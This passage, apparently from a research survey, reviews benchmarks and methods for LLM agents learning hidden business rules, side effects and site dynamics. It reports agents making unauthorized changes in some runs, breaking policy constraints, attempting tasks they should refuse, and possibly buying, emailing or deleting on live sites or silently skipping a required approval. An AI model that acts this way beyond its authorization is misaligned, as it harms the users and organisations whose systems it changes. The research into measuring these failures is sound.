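The evidence for the representation gap is narrower than the main text suggests. The main text attributes 73.5% of errors to confusing readable names with unique identifiers, but the appendix gives that figure as the share of errors in one field, the user's identifier, where models often wrote a username instead. For incident identifiers, the share was 91.2%. The mistake is clearly common, but it doesn't explain three quarters of all failures. It is also one of the easier mistakes to fix, since an interface could look up the identifier for a name.

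The prediction scores don't directly measure risk either. Many of the changes are bookkeeping, such as entries that record how long an incident has been open. A model could miss all these entries and still predict that a fourth item lowers a user's clearance. The models also had no starting state for the first action in a sequence, so they sometimes couldn't determine a field's old value.

### With the rules in the prompt

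Prediction scores from a single setting can't show whether a model lacks the rules or can't apply them. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), most of them at ServiceNow, separated the two problems by changing what the model could read. Their new benchmark, CascadeBench, uses invented tables that no model could have memorized and doesn't score bookkeeping fields. In each example, one action triggers a chain of three to seven business rules.

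Each model predicted the changes under three conditions: without the rules, with database queries to look them up, and with all the relevant rules in its prompt. These are the IoU scores.

| Model | No rules | Looks up the rules | All relevant rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
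| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |

Giving the models the rules roughly quadrupled their scores, which is strong evidence that they were missing information they could use. Models that looked the rules up got about 70% of the benefit of having them all in the prompt. But even with every relevant rule in the prompt, the models scored only about 40%, or about 60% with credit for naming the right field but the wrong value.

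Nair and colleagues examined two of these predictions by hand. In one, a change to an invoice triggered six rules and 44 changes. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly. In both cases, the model found at least three quarters of the changes made by the first two rules and almost none of those made by the last rules. When a rule updated several records, the model tended to predict a change to just one. These are only two examples, but they fit the earlier results on formal plans, where models given all the rules still lost track of their effects.

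Training Gemma-4-31B on past changes raised its CascadeBench score only from 38.0% to 41.3%, although the trained model scored 91.6% on data like its training data. This makes sense because each company writes its own business rules and can change them at any time, so a model that has learned one company's workflows will sometimes be confidently wrong about another's.

ServiceNow stores its business rules as records that an agent with the right permissions can read, so whether a workflow is hidden can depend on what access the agent is given. If a company doesn't want to share audit logs with an agent, it may be easier to share the rules, which the agent can read before it acts.

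### Newer models and learned rules

Gupta and colleagues tested models from late 2025. In October 2026, *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* reported results for newer models on 20 of the 50 tasks. It compared plain ReAct agents with agents in a harness called E-Ledger, which uses code to check each action against the company's policies and keeps a record of the current state. E-Ledger also stores hidden rules that a method called WorldAbduct learns from earlier attempts.

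| Model | Plain agent: completed | Completed without a violation | E-Ledger with learned rules: completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55% | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 40% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 55% | 35% | 80% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 25% | 85% | 80% |

The plain agents did considerably better than those of late 2025, which completed 2% to 8% of tasks without a violation. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better understanding of side effects, because correct refusals count as completed tasks. If three of the ten templates are infeasible, so are six of the 20 test tasks, and an agent that refused all six would score 30% without carrying out any task. Each task is also worth five percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

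The results with E-Ledger are more informative about hidden effects. When E-Ledger had the policy checks but no learned rules, agents using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash still broke a constraint in 15% of attempts. Agent-C's formal checks had prevented every violation in the online shop, but such checks depend on accurate information about the state. A program that still lists X's clearance as 4 will approve the transfer of E.

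With the finished harness, GLM-5.3 Flash completed 15 of 20 tasks (75%) without a violation. Removing the learned rules lowered this to eight tasks (40%), while removing the record of the current state lowered it to 65% and removing the policy checks lowered it to 70%. Supplying the hidden rules therefore helped this model more than either of the other two parts.

WorldAbduct learns these rules by experiment. When something in a trajectory changes without an obvious cause, a language model proposes an explanation and tests it in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, its first explanation was that the system automatically raised the recorded cost of equipment worth more than $10,000. It then tested cheaper items and their costs changed too, so its revised explanation was that the change happened whenever someone created a record. The researchers compared the 54 rules learned for the four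 models with the actual workflows and judged 49 fully correct, five incomplete and none wrong.

This setting favors learning, however. The test tasks are new variations on the same ten templates as the training tasks, so WorldAbduct had already practiced the workflows it was tested on.

### Side effects without hidden workflows

In other workplace benchmarks, many side effects come from the agent's own choices. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with the changes the user had authorized. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email shouldn't also comment on a related internal ticket.

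Agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of those that met the goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the other tasks, only 4.1% of runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change. In World of Workflows, 83% of the successful attempts with tool responses broke a constraint. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an agent can see in its trajectory that it sent an extra email, whereas it can't see what a workflow did.

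*EnterpriseOps-Gym* is larger, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 37.4% of tasks. Giving agents a human-written plan raised success by 14 to 35 percentage points, so choosing the right steps was a large part of the difficulty. Agents also often attempted tasks they should have refused, causing unintended changes. The best model refused 53.9% of the infeasible tasks.

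Newer models make few such mistakes on simpler office tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9%. The best agent of 2024 completed 43%. None of the three studies that used World of Workflows tested Fable 5. Its WorkBench score is weak evidence of how it would do there, because an agent can choose every action carefully and still set off a workflow it doesn't know about.

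## Unfamiliar websites: learning unstated rules by exploring

WorldAbduct learned an enterprise system's hidden rules by running experiments in fresh copies of it. An agent on an unfamiliar website usually has no copy to experiment on, but it may be able to explore the site before it receives a task. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, published in November 2025, tested how much an agent can learn by exploring first.

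### Two kinds of mismatch

The paper distinguishes two ways a new environment can cause an agent to fail. Its example is an invented travel site where the agent must book a flight.

- A syntactic mismatch concerns names and formats. The agent tries to click "Search" and fill in "destination", but this site calls the button "Go" and the field "dest_field". The commands are invalid and fail at once.
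- A semantic mismatch concerns what actions do. The agent clicks "Go" and expects a list of flights, but the site opens a pop-up that asks it to confirm the date. The click worked, but the agent's plan no longer fits the situation.

The first kind resembles the format errors that ALIGN's interface corrected in M³ToolEval. The second is a misunderstanding of the transition function T, and it includes unexpected effects as well as hidden preconditions. An agent can often fix a syntactic mismatch by reading the page more carefully, because the right names are on it. It can't discover the pop-up that way, so it has to click the button or learn about the pop-up from someone who has.

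### A vector for names and formats

The remedy for syntactic mismatch slightly shifts the model's choice of words. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final internal representation H by a matrix W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The method adds a vector δ, called the adaptation vector:

scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ = HWᵀ + δWᵀ.

At each step, a small training update adjusts δ to make the model better at predicting the text already in its prompt. If "Go" and "dest_field" appear there, their scores rise. The vector δ returns to zero at the start of each attempt. One update per step adds about 3% to the running time.

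The added term δWᵀ is the same at every position in the text, so it can make "Go" more likely in general but can't represent a rule such as "Go opens a calendar if no date is selected". The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial models such as GPT-4.1.

### Exploring before the first task

The remedy for semantic mismatch, which the researchers call dynamics grounding, takes place before the agent has any tasks.

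1. A language model invents ten users for the site, each with their own habits and interests. One might be a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens if they search for a flight without selecting a date.
2. An agent plays each user for up to 30 steps. It can see what it has learned so far, and its instructions encourage it to try something new.
3. After each action, a model compares the page before and after, and writes down what changed.
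4. Another model, OpenAI's o3, removes trivial and repetitive entries. The rest go into the agent's prompt for every later task on that site.

The encouragement to try new things resembles the penalty for repeated observations in ALFWorld, but it works through the prompt rather than through training.

Each entry consists of a starting state, an action and the resulting change. In the travel example, an entry would record that clicking "Go" on the main page opened a calendar. This describes one event, not a general rule, so the agent still has to work out that the calendar opened because no date was selected.

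The researchers also used the method on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls in areas such as file systems, travel and messaging. There, a model invents goals instead of users, such as finding out whether the file-creation command accepts a path or only a name. The filter's instructions include a precondition as an example of an entry worth keeping: searching messages while nobody is logged in returns an error that explains the problem.

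The filter cut the entries for each website from 334 to between 18 and 53. All five sites started with exactly 334, which is odd because the agents could stop at any time. Filtering is risky when preconditions are hidden, because violating one often produces no visible change. Under its instructions, o3 should keep cases where an action unexpectedly changed nothing, but the appendix lists "no change" among the kinds of entry it removed. o3 also removed an entry about a button that opens a dialog, although the calendar in the travel example is the same sort of event. Whether an entry is worth keeping depends on whether the agent would have expected the result, which o3 has to guess.

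### Results by model and site

WebArena has 812 tasks on working imitations of popular websites. These are the success rates on all three benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Help given | WebArena | BFCL | τ-bench, airline | τ-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 30.0 | 55.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Exploration | 35.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 12.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Trained world model | 13.5 | – | – | – |
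| GPT-4o mini | Exploration | 18.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 17.0 | 18.5 | 21.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Adaptation vector | 18.0 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Exploration | 20.0 | 22.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both | 21.0 | 21.0 | – | – |

An earlier method trains a separate model, called a world model, to predict what each action will do. Training took 870 practice tasks, and simulating actions takes about 140 seconds per step, whereas exploration took 50 visits and no training.

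The BFCL scores are consistent with 200 tasks, so exploration gained GPT-4.1 about 17 tasks and Qwen2.5-14B seven. The adaptation vector gained Qwen three.

The researchers did not try exploration on τ-bench because, they said, it has no observable state transitions to learn. That claim seems too strong, since the agent in τ-bench's shop changes a database and the shop has rules, such as a limit of one exchange per order. A better reason might be that exploring would require a simulated customer to talk to.

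On WebArena, the effect depended heavily on the site. Each cell shows the success rate without and with the rules from exploration.

| Site | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 180 | 48% → 45% | 9% → 18% | 20% → 23% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% → 27% | 12% → 14% | 14% → 13% |
| Shop | 187 | 37% → 33% | 18% → 26% | 22% → 24% |
| Reddit (forum) | 106 | 29% → 42% | 8% → 14% | 13% → 23% |
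| Map | 109 | 28% → 31% | 12% → 19% | 13% → 20% |
| Several sites | 48 | 2% → 23% | 12% → 12% | 6% → 10% |

In the paper's most prominent result, GPT-4.1 went from solving one of the 48 tasks that span several sites (2%) to solving 11 (23%). But GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, solved six with or without the rules. It probably didn't understand the sites better than GPT-4.1, so something other than missing rules may have held GPT-4.1 back in its first run.

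The overall gain for GPT-4.1 also looks doubtful. Weighting the site results by number of tasks gives about 274 tasks solved (33.8%) without the rules and 281 (34.6%) with them, whereas the published averages are 30% and 35%. The same calculation comes within a percentage point of the published averages for the other two models. GPT-4o mini gained about 49 tasks and Qwen2.5-14B about 27, so the evidence that exploration helps is better for these weaker models.

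GPT-4.1 gained about 27 tasks on the forum, the map and the multi-site tasks, and lost about 20 on the other three sites. The researchers suggest that simpler sites such as the shop behave as people expect, so the rules add little except length to the prompt. That may be true for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o mini gained eight points on the same shop, so rules that are unnecessary for one model can still help another.

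A model can also do its own exploring. On WebArena, GPT-4o mini reached 19% with rules it had found itself and 18% with rules found by GPT-4.1, while Qwen2.5-14B reached 20% either way. Exploring helped more than filtering on BFCL, where unfiltered entries raised the score by 5.5 points to 61.0% and filtering them added another 3.0 points.

The adaptation vector's gains are small enough to be due to chance. Under the standard settings, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 completed one more BFCL task with the vector than without it, and the 32B version completed one fewer.

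### Learning from practice tasks

An agent that explores without a task can't predict which rules it will need. In two methods from 2024, agents learned from attempts at practice tasks instead, and both methods did very well on ALFWorld.

In *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), one agent writes its plan as Python code, and a second agent updates a list of up to 12 rules after each attempt. If an attempt goes wrong, the second agent first decides whether a rule was missing or the first agent ignored one. Running this process with GPT-4-turbo on 36 training tasks cost about $14. One rule came from an attempt to pick up a second statue while holding the first. ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens", and the agent concluded that it could hold only one object at a time.

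With the finished manual, GPT-4-turbo solved 97.4% of the 134 unseen tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 86.2%. ReAct agents given 12 worked examples solved 76.8% with GPT-4-turbo and 41.9% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of the gain came from code that AutoManual stored from successful attempts. GPT-4-turbo reached 88.1% with the stored code alone and 89.5% with the rules but without the stored code. On websites, AutoManual raised success on WebArena's forum tasks from 51.1% to 65.1%.

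WALL-E learns from wrong predictions. A language model predicts whether an action will succeed, and the system compares the prediction with what happens. The model then proposes rules about when actions fail and translates them into code. A program discards any rule that contradicts a recorded result and selects a small set of the remaining rules that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible. During a task, WALL-E checks each action against these rules in advance and reports why it would fail if a rule predicts failure.

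*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reached 95% on the same 134 tasks using GPT-3.5-Instruct. One of the 11 rules in its final list is that heating fails unless the agent is holding the object, which ALIGN's printed rules got wrong. The list leaves out some preconditions, such as opening a closed fridge before taking something out. This may be deliberate, since the selection drops rules that only repeat what the model already predicts correctly.

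Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in the game Minecraft, where a plain agent completed 37% of tasks. Having the agent predict the results of its actions raised this only to 38%, but using learned rules to improve those predictions raised it to 69%.

On ALFWorld, WALL-E also used a script to turn the simulator's text into a record of where the agent was and what it was holding. This removed much of the state aliasing, because two failures with the same message now came with different records.

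### SEAL: changing the hints during training

Rules in a prompt mostly help in the environment they came from. SEAL, by Hu and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to handle failures better in general, and adds a diagnosis of each attempt.

A fixed program labels every turn, for example as having a missing tool call, an unnecessary one or an incorrect resulting state. SEAL uses these labels to choose which hints to add to the training environment in the next round, such as a reminder to check the state before changing it. It also uses them to set how much each attempt counts in the current update, from half to twice the normal amount. Hints never include the correct calls or answers, and SEAL removes all of them before testing, so a higher score has to come from the model itself.

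Hu and colleagues trained three models on 400 BFCL tasks and tested them on 400 others. Their test included tasks with missing tools, missing details or very long contexts, so the scores aren't comparable with the BFCL results above.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Environment Tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75% | 9.25% | 11.50% | 14.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00% | 30.75% | 37.00% | 40.25% |
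| ToolACE-2-8B | 32.00% | 38.50% | 43.25% | 46.75% |

Environment Tuning is an earlier method that uses hand-written hints and rewards for partial progress. For Qwen2.5-7B, SEAL solved 38 more tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning and 13 more than Environment Tuning.

The two parts of SEAL, its hints and its weights, seem to depend on each other. With fixed hints and equal weights, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.75%. Changing only the hints gave 34.50% and changing only the weights gave 35.50%, but changing both gave 40.25%. One possible reason is that reweighting has no effect when every attempt at a task fails, and better hints can produce the first successes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of this interaction is uncertain.

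After training, the model still guesses the airport codes for the flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook instead of looking them up first. It gets the same misleading message, but now it looks up the codes and tries again. This suggests it has learned that an error may mean it skipped a step, which is useful with tools it has never seen. That fits its results on τ²-bench's shop, which wasn't part of its training. Its success rate there rose from 16.67% to 26.32%, compared with 19.30% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

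SEAL needs much more information than exploration does, because its labels rely on a checker with access to the correct state after each turn. Such a checker is available for a benchmark but not for an unfamiliar website. The labels also don't identify skipped prerequisites. In the flight example, the checker detects only that the tools returned the wrong result.

### Can current models discover rules unaided?

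GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 were old models by the end of 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games launched in March 2026, is a better test of newer models. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees a grid of colored cells, its progress and the available inputs, but nobody tells it what the objects are, what the inputs do or how to complete a level.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns 100% for matching the human baseline, up to 115% for beating it, and less for using more actions. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. An agent that finds the rules by trying everything therefore gets a low score even if it finishes.

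The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. The other scores come from results ARC Prize released on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

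The best models can therefore discover unstated rules without help, at least in these games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to plan and to keep track of the game's state.

From one move to the next, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to save, while the adapter also preserves its reasoning. The gap of about 30 points between the two setups for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that many of its remaining failures come from forgetting what it had already worked out. Agents in ALFWorld similarly forgot which cabinets they had searched.

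An agent that scores high on ARC-AGI-3 may not do as well on websites. ARC Prize calibrates the games with human testers, so people can solve all of them, and a wrong move does little more than lower the score. The scores also depend on planning and reading a grid, as well as discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with unstated rules, separates these skills better by comparing play with and without the rules given. It also tests text versions of five games modeled on ARC-AGI-3 to see how much of the difficulty is visual.

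### The limits of learning by trial

Exploration uses about 7 million tokens per WebArena site, or about 46,000 for each of the site's roughly 150 tasks. That may be worthwhile when there are so many tasks, but it almost certainly isn't for someone who only wants to book one flight.

Some experiments also can't be undone. WebArena's sites are private copies, so an agent exploring them in the role of a curious customer can place orders without real consequences. On a live site, the same agent might buy a ticket, email a stranger or delete a record, and the instruction to try new things makes this more likely. Restricting it to read-only actions would be much safer, but it would then learn nothing about what happens when it buys, sends or deletes something.

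An agent can also miss a rule by never running into it. If each visit has probability p of triggering a rule, and the visits are independent, the chance of missing it in n visits is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each visit has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a rule, an agent that makes ten visits has a 35% chance of never triggering it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in AutoManual, whose agents explore too little on difficult tasks because they only try solutions based on what they already know.

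Learned rules can also be wrong. One of WALL-E's rules for Minecraft is that gathering resources fails in the dark. It often does, because of hostile creatures, but it sometimes works, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent this kind of randomness. This mistake can persist because an agent that follows the rule stops gathering in the dark and never encounters the successes that would disprove it.

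A language model that writes down rules can also invent them. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* prompts the model to extract rules on BFCL by relying strictly on the log of what happened. But the prompt's worked example includes a rule about creating a file, even though no file is created in the example's log. A model that copied this example too closely would describe what it expected to happen instead of what the log recorded. Even correct rules don't always help, since AutoManual's agents sometimes ignored their rules.

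An agent can't learn some rules by ordinary exploration. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, but its website lets any employee click "Refund". An exploring agent would correctly record that clicking the button issues the refund. Everything it can observe would be the same without the approval rule, so it would need to read the shop's policy or hear from someone who knows it. The recorded entry might even make a silent violation more likely, because it gives the agent a quick way to finish the task. By contrast, an agent may be able to detect a hidden side effect by rereading the affected records.
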